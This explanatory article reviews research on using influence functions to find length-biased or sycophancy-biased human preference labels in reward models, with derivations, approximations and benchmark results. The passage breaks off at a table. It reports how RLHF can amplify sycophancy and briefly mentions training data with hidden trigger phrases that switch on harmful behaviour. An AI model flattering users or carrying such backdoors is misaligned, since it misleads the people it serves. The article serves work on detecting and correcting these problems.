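# Using influence functions to find biased or noisy human feedback in reward models

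## How can the effect of one human judgement on a reward model be measured?

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgements. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which can score any answer, and then use its scores to train the assistant. Some of the comparisons are careless, and others are biased towards long or flattering answers. An influence function, a statistical tool from the 1970s, estimates how much one training example changes a trained model, without retraining it. Developers can use it to find the comparisons that seem to do the most harm to a reward model, so that people can check, reverse or remove them.

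Min, Lee and colleagues, from Columbia University and KAIST in South Korea, asked whether influence functions could find biased labels in preference data and help labellers improve their own judgements. They published the work, *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna in July 2025.

### From comparisons to a reward model

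*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they use the reward model to score the language model's answers and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages, along with training on worked examples and on tasks whose results a program can check. Much preference data now comes from AI judges, but Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

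The unit of this data is the preference pair: a prompt, two answers to it, and a label saying which answer the labeller chose. The other answer is the rejected one. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

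Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training minimises the average of the loss

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

over all pairs. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so pairs that contradict the model pull on it hardest. Only differences count, since adding a constant to every score changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), and that makes the mathematics below fairly simple.

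### Noise and bias

A label records which answer the labeller preferred, but not why. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that a reward model can therefore reproduce a bad habit of the labellers without anyone seeing what causes it.

Wrong labels are called label noise if they follow no pattern, as when a tired labeller clicks the wrong button, and labeller bias if they do. In the best-known bias, labellers pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough, whatever its content. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among chosen ones and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew. This doesn't prove the labels are wrong, because longer answers are sometimes better. A blanket penalty on length therefore discards good labels along with bad ones. The same paper cites two corrections for length that made reward models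 less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where labellers favoured the longer answer.

Sycophancy bias is the habit of choosing answers that agree with or flatter the user, even when the answers are inaccurate or unhelpful. Lambert considers it harder to catch than wordiness because labelling instructions seldom cover it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* why more data corrects for noise but not for bias. Errors that are independent and centred on a stable preference average out as the dataset grows, but a persistent error in one direction does not, even when every labeller works alone. They hypothesise that stress among labellers causes such an error. They have not yet tested this, but the argument about averaging holds for any shared habit.

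### Why accuracy hides bad labels

The usual check on a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. It doesn't measure how much higher that score is. Suppose 90% of careful labellers would choose answer A over answer B, and random errors reverse 30% of all labels. A is then chosen in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the comparisons. The score difference that fits the data shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66, but A still scores higher, so accuracy on that pair stays the same.

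Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran the experiment at scale on Anthropic-HH, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons of assistant answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs. Wu then trained reward models based on DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion), and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs. The reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen answer outscores the rejected one, halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points at 10% swapped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it fell by 17.4 points to chance.

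The smaller margin matters because the ranking of answers also changed. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa already ranked 11% of the test pairs in the opposite order from the clean model. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picked answers with the clean model. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption rose and vanished at 50%, while the corrupted models' own scores for the picked answers kept increasing.

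The scores also came to depend more on answer length. The Pearson correlation between length and reward was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. With 50% swapped, it fell to 0.15 because the scores bunched around zero. The rank correlation reached 0.39, however, so the model still sorted answers partly by length even when trained on pure noise. The rise from 0.16 to 0.29 is a safer figure than Wu's headline comparison of 0.16 with 0.39, which mixes Pearson and rank correlations.

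The effect of label errors depends heavily on which pairs contain them. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, but swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Labellers are also unreliable at catching these errors. When Wu showed 50 online workers the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, they objected in only 9% of 200 trials.

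All these swaps are noise, or at least don't depend on what the answers say. Labeller bias should be even harder to detect, because the held-out pairs normally come from the same labellers. If those labellers favour longer answers, a reward model that has learned to do the same gets higher accuracy on the held-out pairs.

### How biased comparisons lead to agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when biased labels make an assistant sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and pairs of answers in which one endorses the belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they convert the probability $P$ that labellers prefer the endorsing answer to log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. They measure bias by averaging these log-odds over the pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the endorsing answer's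 reward minus the correcting answer's, so a positive average means that endorsing answers get higher rewards on average.

The reward model may not favour agreement even if most labellers do. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer the endorsing answer on nine pairs, but only 1% do on a tenth. The log-odds are +0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, which average about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. When real preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model badly, agreement still gets more reward if the bias exceeds a bound that grows with the model's error.

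The reward model is then used to train the assistant. In the idealised version, RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the training. Answers with high reward become more common, along with whatever traits they share. Shapira and colleagues prove that weak training increases agreement with false beliefs if answers endorsing those beliefs have a higher average reward than answers that don't. Under strong training, a few endorsing answers with extreme scores can determine whether agreement rises. The effect is small if the starting model almost never endorses the error, because there are few such answers to amplify.

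The experiments used public reward models, with 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average reward. As N grew, picking the highest-reward answer of N made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This is good evidence for the link between reward and behaviour. But the experiments start from finished reward models, so the link between labels and reward rests on the proof, which assumes unlimited data. A developer also can't use an average over a population of labellers to identify which of 100,000 comparisons to recheck.

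### The influence score

The direct way to measure one pair's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for each of 100,000 pairs would take 100,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a faster method from statistics into modern machine learning. It calculates, without retraining, how the trained parameters would shift if the pair had slightly more weight.

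Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on pair $i$, and $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$ for the average training loss, with its minimum at $\hat\theta$. Add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to pair $i$, and the minimum moves to

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big[ R(\theta) + \varepsilon\, \ell_i(\theta) \big].$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

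$$\nabla R(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss $R$. It describes how the loss curves around the minimum. In directions where the loss curves steeply, one pair can move the parameters very little because the other pairs hold them in place.

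The last ingredient is a validation set, a small set of preference pairs whose labels people trust. With $L_{\text{val}}$ for the total loss on it, the chain rule gives the influence score that Min and colleagues use:

$$I_i = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

A pair with a positive score is harmful, because giving it more weight raises the validation loss, and a pair with a negative score is helpful. Min and colleagues call pairs with positive scores "negatively-contributing", which is easy to misread. Deleting a pair is equivalent to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, which changes the validation loss by about $-I_i/n$.

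The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. Otherwise $H$ may have no inverse. Reward models built on language models do not meet either assumption. Their loss is not convex, and Lambert notes that developers usually stop after a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Koh and Liang tested the formula on an image classifier that had not converged. They added a small constant to the diagonal of $H$ (damping) to make it invertible, and predicted and actual changes in loss still correlated at 0.86. This is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters and classified handwritten digits.

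The choice of validation set matters as much as the formula. Koh and Liang also looked for mislabelled emails in a spam dataset by measuring each email's influence on itself, which requires no trusted set. This suits random errors, which stand out from their neighbours. Pairs that share a bias reinforce one another, and a model that has learned the bias predicts their labels well, so exposing them takes labels from outside the dataset. A pair then counts as harmful only by the standard of those labels. Min and colleagues therefore match the validation set to the bias. To look for length bias, for example, they use pairs whose chosen answers are short and helpful.

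### A worked example

For example, suppose a reward model has two features, quality and length, each with a weight of 0.5. We assume the Hessian is the identity matrix, so both weights are equally easy to move. In one training pair, the chosen answer is worse by 1 and longer by 2 than the rejected one, so the feature difference is $d = (-1, +2)$. In the only validation pair, the chosen answer is better by 1 and shorter by 1, so the difference is $v = (+1, -1)$.

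The training pair's chosen answer leads by 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. The gradient of its loss is $-\sigma(-0.5)\,d$, or −0.38 × (−1, +2) = (0.38, −0.76). In the validation pair the two answers tie, and the gradient is −0.5 × (1, −1) = (−0.5, 0.5). The score is therefore

$$I = -\big[(-0.5)(0.38) + (0.5)(-0.76)\big] \approx +0.57.$$

The pair is harmful because giving it more weight in training lowers the reward model's weight on quality and raises its weight on length. Fitting the validation pair requires the opposite changes.

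If the label is reversed, the difference becomes (+1, −2). The model scores the newly chosen answer 0.5 lower than the other, so the gradient grows to −0.62 × (1, −2) and the influence score is about −0.93. With 1,000 training pairs, deleting the original pair would lower the validation loss by roughly 0.0006, and reversing its label would lower it by roughly 0.0015.

A positive score does not prove that a label is wrong. For example, if a pair's chosen answer is better by 1 and longer by 3, the label is right, but the score against the same validation pair is +0.12 because the pair raises the length weight more than the quality weight. A person still has to read the flagged pairs.

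The example is also simplified by using the identity matrix in place of the true Hessian. If the training loss had four times the curvature along length as along quality, the first pair's score would fall from 0.57 to 0.28. With two features, the true Hessian is easy to write down and invert, but for a model with billions of parameters it is far too large to build.

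## How are the scores computed for a model with eight billion parameters?

Min and colleagues built their reward models from Llama-3-8B, Meta's open language model with eight billion parameters, by adding a layer that outputs a score. The full Hessian of a model this size would have 64 billion billion entries. They avoided building it by training only a small share of the parameters, approximating the Hessian with gradients, and compressing those gradients enough to fit on an ordinary disk.

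### A Hessian made of gradients

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a correction to each large weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. Min and colleagues used a rank of 16. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the thin matrices then hold 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. In total, Min and colleagues trained 41,947,136 parameters, about 0.5% of the model, so each preference pair's gradient contains that many numbers. The Hessian for these parameters alone would still take up about seven petabytes.

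Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, found a way around this matrix. (Kwon is also one of Min's co-authors.) They start from a statistical identity that holds when the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, as a reward model's loss is. The expected Hessian then equals the expected product of the gradient with itself, so first derivatives are enough:

$$H \approx G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i g_i^\top, \qquad g_i = \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

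The identity assumes labels drawn from the model's predictions, but $G$ uses the labels in the data. If one answer in a pair scores 2 higher than the other, the model gives it a 0.88 probability of being chosen. The curvature of the loss with respect to the score difference is then 0.105, whichever answer the labeller picks. The squared gradient is 0.014 if the labeller picks the higher-scoring answer and 0.78 if not. Weighted by the model's probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, these average to 0.105, which equals the curvature. But if labellers pick the lower-scoring answer more often than the model predicts, $G$ overstates the curvature.

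$G$ also has no inverse, because its rank is at most the number of training pairs, and Min and colleagues had 15,000 pairs for 42 million parameters. Damping again fixes this. Kwon and colleagues set the damping constant $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average squared gradient entry. They also treat each layer separately, which ignores interactions between layers.

### Swapping the average and the inverse

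The damped matrix is still too large to invert. DataInf therefore inverts a separate matrix for each pair and averages the results, instead of averaging first and then inverting:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

This helps because the Sherman-Morrison formula gives the inverse for a single pair directly:

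$$\big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + g_i \cdot g_i}\Big)$$

Write $v$ for the gradient of the validation loss. Putting the approximate inverse into the influence score of pair $k$ leaves only dot products:

$$I_k \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(v\cdot g_i)(g_i \cdot g_k)}{\lambda + g_i\cdot g_i} - v\cdot g_k\right]$$

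The last term compares the pair's gradient directly with the validation set's gradient and makes the score positive when the two point in opposite directions. The sum moves the score toward zero for effects that the pair shares with many other training pairs.

The swap is not exact. Suppose a model has one trainable parameter, two pairs have squared gradients of 1 and 9, and $\lambda$ is 1. The exact calculation averages the squared gradients to get 5, adds 1 and inverts, which gives 0.167. DataInf adds 1 to each squared gradient, inverts 2 and 10 separately, and averages 0.5 and 0.1, which gives 0.30, or 80% too much. The two calculations would agree if both squared gradients were 5, because the error comes from variation between gradients. In a model with more parameters, gradients vary more in some directions than in others, so the swap can change the ranking of pairs as well as their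 scores. An equal error in every direction would only rescale the scores.

DataInf's correction for curvature is also limited. Each pair's term shrinks only one direction, by less than 100%, so after averaging over pairs, the shrinkage summed over all directions is still less than 100%. The correction therefore matters only when many pairs' gradients share a direction. If the gradients point in thousands of different directions, hardly any direction shrinks noticeably, and the score is close to a plain comparison of gradients, $-v\cdot g_k/\lambda$.

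### Compressing the gradients

One gradient takes 160 MB, so storing the gradients of 100,000 pairs would take 15.6 TB. DataInf avoids storing them by computing every gradient at least twice. Min and colleagues compute each gradient once and store a shorter version of it, using OPORP (one permutation and one random projection). OPORP shuffles the entries of the gradient, multiplies each by +1 or −1 at random, divides the list into equal bins and adds up the entries in each bin. Every gradient gets the same shuffle and the same signs.

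For example, the vector (4, 1, −2, 3) can be shortened to two numbers, one per bin. Shuffling it gives, say, (−2, 4, 3, 1), and applying the signs (+, −, +, +) gives (−2, −4, 3, 1). Adding the two entries in each bin gives (−6, 4). The same shuffle and signs turn a second vector, (3, 0, −1, 2), into (−4, 2). The dot product of the original vectors is 20, and that of the short ones is 32. With this shuffle, other choices of signs would give 8, 12 or 28, and the four possible results average exactly 20.

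Two bins are far too few for a good estimate, but Min and colleagues use 65,536, which makes the typical error about 0.4% of the product of the two vectors' lengths. This error is small compared with the dot product of gradients that clearly agree or conflict, but it can be larger than the dot product of two almost unrelated gradients.

Compression shrinks each gradient 640-fold, to 256 KB, so the gradients for 100,000 pairs take up 24.4 GB. Computing and compressing those gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the scores then took 92.3 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours. A developer can reuse the stored gradients to look for a different bias in the same reward model, and needs to compute gradients only for the new validation set.

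Min and colleagues compared the two methods on data in which they had planted biased labels. They measured each method's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random biased pair above a random unbiased one (chance is 0.5). For length bias, the AUC was 0.800 with compression and 0.794 without. For sycophancy bias it was 0.711 and 0.715, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.93. Compression therefore had little effect on the results, but this comparison can't detect errors that the swap introduces into both methods.

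### How close the scores come to exact influence

Kwon and colleagues proved that, if the gradients and the damping are bounded, the error the swap causes in a layer's inverse grows at most with the square of the number of trainable parameters in that layer. Doubling the LoRA rank doubles that number and quadruples the limit on the error. They conclude that DataInf suits LoRA, which keeps the number small. But this is a worst-case limit and a poor guide to the error in practice.

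To measure the error, they used RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough for them to compute "exact" scores by inverting the damped $G$ layer by layer. Comparing DataInf's scores with these isolates the error of the swap. They fine-tuned the model on four two-way text classification tasks after reversing 20% of the training labels. On one task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact scores at rank 1. The correlation was 0.50 for a plain comparison of gradients and 0.45 for LiSSA, an older iterative method. DataInf was the closest of the three at ranks 1, 2 and 4, but its correlation generally fell as the rank rose. Min and colleagues used rank 16 on a much larger model, where the agreement could well be lower than 0.64.

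An inaccurate estimate of influence can still detect wrong labels well. In the same study, DataInf found the reversed labels about as well as exact influence did, and sometimes better. On one task it took 13 seconds, while the exact calculation took over three hours. Kwon and colleagues suggest that exact influence may also flag correct but ambiguous examples, because these can strongly affect a model.

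*Toward Efficient Influence Function* (Zhang and Amiri, 2025) later repeated the search for reversed labels with a RoBERTa model, and its results were less favourable to DataInf. At rank 2, influence computed from the full gradients had a higher AUC than DataInf on three of the four tasks, by 0.04 to 0.08, and a lower one on the fourth. At rank 8, the paper compared DataInf with methods that shorten the gradients first and then invert the resulting small Hessian. All of these methods, including one that keeps only a random subset of the gradient's entries, beat DataInf on every task. The margins were mostly 0.03 to 0.06, and on some tasks the results varied by more than that between runs.

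Min and colleagues compress the gradients but still use DataInf's swap, which is the method's main source of error. A Hessian for 65,536 compressed entries would take up about 17 GB, which is small enough to invert directly, so they could have tried the calculation without the swap.

### Failures on larger language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make the broadest criticism in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They used LoRA to fine-tune two chat models, Llama-2 and Mistral, with about seven billion parameters each. They checked whether DataInf, LiSSA and a plain comparison of gradients could trace a model's answer to the right training examples. They tested these methods against representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on two texts and needs no gradients.

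One task was to find the source of harmful answers in a mix of 20 harmful examples and 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. The table gives the results for Llama-2. "Top example" is how often the highest-ranked training example was harmful, and "top 20" is the share of harmful examples among the 20 highest-ranked.

| Harmful share of data | DataInf, top example | DataInf, top 20 | Similarity, top example | Similarity, top 20 |
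|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 58.8% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| 25% | 52.5% | 24.0% | 97.5% | 49.7% |
| 8% | 7.3% | 13.6% | 97.7% | 51.3% |

When 8% of the data was harmful, DataInf's top choice was no better than a random pick. This is worrying for preference data, where biased labels may be just as rare. Representation similarity kept ranking a harmful example first but missed about half of the others, and on Mistral it missed 84% of them. Someone cleaning a dataset needs to find most of the bad examples, so similarity is less useful for this than its first-place accuracy suggests.

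Results on the other tasks were similar. When the training data contained hidden trigger phrases that switched on harmful behaviour, DataInf's top choice on Llama-2 had the right trigger 73% of the time with one trigger and 26% with five. The top choice by similarity had the right trigger every time. When matching a test example to training examples of the same class, DataInf scored 33% on emotions and 39% on grammatical transformations, but 99% on arithmetic problems.

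One of three explanations Li and colleagues offer is that a fine-tuned model's Hessian has such low rank that its damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which reduces influence to a comparison of gradients. This is a better objection to DataInf than to influence functions in general. The training gradients all lie in the few directions where $G$ isn't zero, so an exact inverse could still change their scores substantially, while DataInf's limited correction often can't. The evidence on this point conflicts. On arithmetic problems, Li and colleagues found DataInf and the plain comparison almost equal, at 99% and 98%. Kwon and colleagues, using a larger Llama-2 and a different measure, had found AUCs of 1.00 and 0.77.

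They also attribute the influence methods' poor results to uncertain convergence. When they computed scores at successive points in fine-tuning, the influence methods had low and unstable accuracy, while similarity remained highly accurate. The influence formula assumes that the model is at a minimum of its training loss, so this problem would remain even with an exact Hessian.

Their most fundamental objection is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests, about 91% of the time. This is weak evidence against the influence score, because the score depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, and the two changes went in different directions. The fine-tuned models ended up 0.18 apart, about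 the distance that two moves of 0.13 at right angles would produce.

### Judging the scores by their results

Of these tests, only Min and colleagues' used reward models. Kwon and colleagues and Zhang and Amiri measured errors on text classifiers, whose two-way choice resembles a preference label. Li and colleagues used models that generate text, and their results may carry over poorly to reward models. Activations largely reflect what a text is about, which helps in finding harmful examples. But reversing a preference label leaves both answers unchanged, so similarity between texts is a weaker clue to the error.

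Min and colleagues accept that their estimates may contain errors, which may grow with the size of the model. They argue that Kwon's limit covers only the worst case and that exact scores are infeasible to compute at this scale, so they judge the method by how well it finds biased labels. That is reasonable for a tool that ranks pairs for people to check, but it doesn't justify using a score to predict how much the validation loss will change. Their main comparison also leaves out the simpler method of comparing gradients directly, so it can't show whether DataInf's correction helps.

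More recent work supports judging influence scores by the results of retraining. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. They ranked the training examples by influence on the unwanted trait, removed the highest-ranked and retrained the model. This reduced the trait in every setting they tried, across two models, four datasets and two traits (malice and sycophancy). Training on only the highest-ranked 10–20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on the full mixture.

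These experiments used EK-FAC, a more elaborate approximation of the Hessian, so they don't show that DataInf works. Also, half of the examples in each dataset were bad, which is the proportion at which DataInf did well in Li and colleagues' test. Kowal and colleagues got better results when they replaced the validation loss with a direction in the model's activations that represents the trait.

Another test used real conversation data, of which only about 2–3% was toxic. The best filter measured how strongly each example's activations pointed in the direction of the trait, which required no gradients. Training on the 5% of the data that it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on the full dataset, with a malice score of 0.8 instead of 2.3 out of 100. The filter was about 20 times faster than influence functions, but it sometimes failed when the training data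 looked unlike the behaviour it caused, as when wrong answers to maths problems made a model malicious.

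## How well do the scores find biased labels?

To test the method, Min and colleagues needed preference data in which they knew which labels were biased, so they reversed labels in Anthropic-HH according to a rule. They then trained a reward model on the altered data and checked whether the reversed pairs got high influence scores.

### Planting the bias

The length-bias experiment used 15,000 pairs sampled from the helpfulness part of the dataset. A random fifth of the labels were set to favour the longer answer. About two-thirds of these already did, so only 984 labels changed, or 6.56% of the training set. This simulates a workforce in which one labeller in five looks only at length.

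For sycophancy bias, Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from a part of the dataset whose answers came from models already trained with RLHF, which makes sycophancy more common. Each answer's sycophancy score was the average of ratings from 1 to 5 by GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro. They reversed 4.17% of the labels, about 626. According to their appendix, these were pairs in which the chosen answer was less sycophantic by under 1.5 points, which left the clearest cases unchanged. This may be a misprint. In the validation data, the chosen answer was less sycophantic in 16% of pairs and tied in 70%, so reversing every pair with a small gap should have changed more than 4% of labels, unless most gaps were large. If they actually reversed the pairs with large gaps, the test was easier than the appendix suggests.

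The ratings are also imperfect. When two researchers rated 100 answers, their combined ratings correlated at 0.56 with the language model's. The researchers' ratings correlated with each other only slightly more strongly, at 0.62.

Min and colleagues drew the validation sets from the same dataset. For length bias, they used the 2,629 validation pairs whose chosen answer was the shorter one (the Concise set). For sycophancy, they used the 171 pairs whose chosen answer had the lower sycophancy rating (the Less Sycophantic set). They describe the chosen answers in the Concise set as helpful and short, but they selected them by length alone. "Helpful" means only that the original labeller preferred the answer, and no expert rechecked the labels. The selection does exclude length bias, since a labeller who picks the shorter answer isn't picking it for being longer. But the shorter answer is always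 the chosen one in this set, so the influence score rewards brevity as well as quality.

### Detection and the reviewer's workload

Min and colleagues found that influence scores had a higher AUC for both biases than four other ways of scoring pairs. Two of the four use the reward model's predictions. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to the label, and entropy measures how evenly the model splits its probability between the two answers. The other two, Mahalanobis distance and k-nearest neighbours, measure how unusual a pair's internal representation in the model is.

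AUC is a poor measure of how much work a detector saves. Min and colleagues also report how many unaltered pairs each detector correctly leaves unflagged when it catches 80% of the reversed ones. The workloads in the table are calculated from those figures and are not in the paper.

| Detector | AUC, length | Pairs to read, length | AUC, sycophancy | Pairs to read, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
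| Influence | 0.800 | 5,500 | 0.711 | 7,800 |
| Confidence | 0.616 | 9,700 | 0.585 | 10,600 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 10,100 | 0.533 | 10,900 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 10,600 | 0.533 | 11,600 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.576 | 10,900 | 0.560 | 11,500 |
| Random order | 0.5 | 12,000 | 0.5 | 12,000 |

About 14% of the 5,500 pairs flagged for length bias had a reversed label, compared with 6.56% of all pairs. For sycophancy bias, it was about 6% of the 7,800 flagged pairs, compared with 4.17% of all pairs. Influence scores therefore cut the reading needed to find each reversed label by about half for length bias and a third for sycophancy bias, though most of the pairs a reviewer reads are still unaltered.

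These percentages understate the method's value in two ways. First, a reviewer who starts with the highest scores will find reversed labels faster at the beginning. Average precision, which averages the share of reversed labels over successive cut-offs, was 0.237 for length and 0.121 for sycophancy. Second, Anthropic-HH already contained wrong labels before the experiment, and these count as false alarms when the method flags them. In a survey described below, 13 of 100 random pairs from the length experiment had a wrong label. If the same share of the false alarms have wrong labels, about a quarter of the 5,500 pairs need correcting.

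The confidence baseline is a fair test of ordinary practice. It ranks pairs in the same order as their reward margins, and *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, includes a method that treats the pairs with the smallest margins as mislabelled. The baseline probably did badly here because the reward model had learned the planted bias after four passes through the data.

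Influence functions find planted errors far more easily when each label has a clear right answer. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) trained a small network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s after relabelling 20% of the 9s as 4s. At one threshold, the method caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and flagged only 0.4% of the others, so about 96% of the flagged images had a wrong label. It did much worse on chest X-rays, where they had changed 20% of the positive diagnoses to negative. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten training images ranked as most harmful had a changed label. They suggest that the model may not have fully learned to read X-rays, and that their Hessian, which covered only the network's last layer, may have been too crude. Preference data is more like the X-rays, since two answers can be almost equally good.

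### Comparison with language models

A developer could also ask a language model to check the labels. Min and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro. They gave each model three example comparisons, asked it to choose the more helpful and honest answer in each pair, and counted a label as biased if the model disagreed with it. This method gives a yes or no for each pair, not a ranking, so they compared detection rates at the same rate of false alarms. On length bias, the detection rate of influence scores was 5.3% higher than GPT-4o's and 25.6% higher than Gemini's. On sycophancy bias, it was 14.8% and 11.9% higher, respectively.

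The lead over GPT-4o on length is small, and the two methods had different tasks. The influence scores used a validation set built to expose one particular bias. The language models had to say which answer was better, with only the examples to hint at the bias: in the length test, the preferred answers in the examples were all concise. More examples didn't help, however. Gemini did no better with 50 than with three, while 50 validation pairs were enough for the influence scores to work well. (Min and colleagues did not repeat this test with GPT-4o, which could not take in as much text.)

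Asking a language model about sycophancy directly could have changed the result. In every pair with a reversed label, the chosen answer had the higher sycophancy rating, compared with only 150 of the 1,071 pairs in the validation data. If the training data is similar to the validation data, comparing the two answers' ratings would give an AUC of at least 0.85, while influence scores gave 0.711. This estimate is circular because the same ratings determined which labels to reverse, and a different model's ratings would do less well. Even so, the experiment can't show that influence functions find sycophancy better than a language model asked to look for it.

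Both language models also date from 2024 and are several generations old. Influence scores may no longer outperform current models, even on the original question.

### Dependence on the validation set

Min and colleagues also measured influence on the other 3,492 validation pairs, in which the chosen answer was the longer one (the Verbose set). The AUC for length bias fell to 0.202, so the reversed pairs mostly ranked among the most helpful. Inverting the original ranking would give almost the same AUC, 0.200.

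In both sets, the chosen answer is the one a labeller found more helpful, so scores that mainly measured quality should have given an AUC above 0.5 on both. Instead, the ranking depended on whether the set favoured short or long answers. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may respond more to length than to quality.

A developer might not need influence functions to find length bias. They could instead rank pairs by how much longer the chosen answer is than the rejected one. The paper gives no result for this method, but its counts allow a rough estimate of the AUC. Every reversed pair has a longer chosen answer, so it ranks above any unaltered pair whose chosen answer is shorter. Those make up between 28% and 39% of the unaltered pairs, depending on whether the proportion comes from the training or the validation data. If the reversed pairs and the remaining unaltered pairs have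 similar differences in length, a reversed pair ranks above one of the remaining pairs about half the time. The AUC would then be roughly 0.64 to 0.70.

The influence scores' 0.800 is clearly better than that. One likely reason is that surprising labels have larger gradients, so a pair with a long chosen answer gets a higher score if the model predicted that the short answer would be preferred. If so, combining the length difference with the model's confidence might work nearly as well, without any Hessian or stored gradients.

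Using all 6,121 validation pairs gave worse results than using the Concise set alone, but the scores could still detect reversed labels. This is some evidence that the scores measure more than length, since the chosen answer is the longer one in most of the pairs. It isn't conclusive, because a reward model trained on length-biased data makes larger errors on the Concise pairs, which gives those pairs more weight in the total.

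Performance stopped improving once the validation set had about 50 pairs for length bias and 100 for sycophancy bias, which an expert could label in a day or two. But the pairs need to resemble the training data, so a developer can't rely on one trusted set for every dataset. Min and colleagues replaced the Concise set with 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, again choosing pairs in which the better answer was shorter. HelpSteer2 has prompts from real ChatGPT users, some of them a single keyword, and answers from a newer model. The AUC fell to 0.620, about the same as the 0.616 of the confidence baseline, which needs no validation set, and slightly below the estimate for length difference alone.

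### Errors in the original labels

Real labeling errors may not follow a known rule as planted ones do, so Min and colleagues trained reward models on the original labels. They then took the 100 pairs with the highest influence scores from each experiment, along with 100 random pairs. Four annotators, including two of the paper's authors, chose the more helpful and honest answer in each pair or declared a tie, without knowing the original labels.

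| Pairs | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
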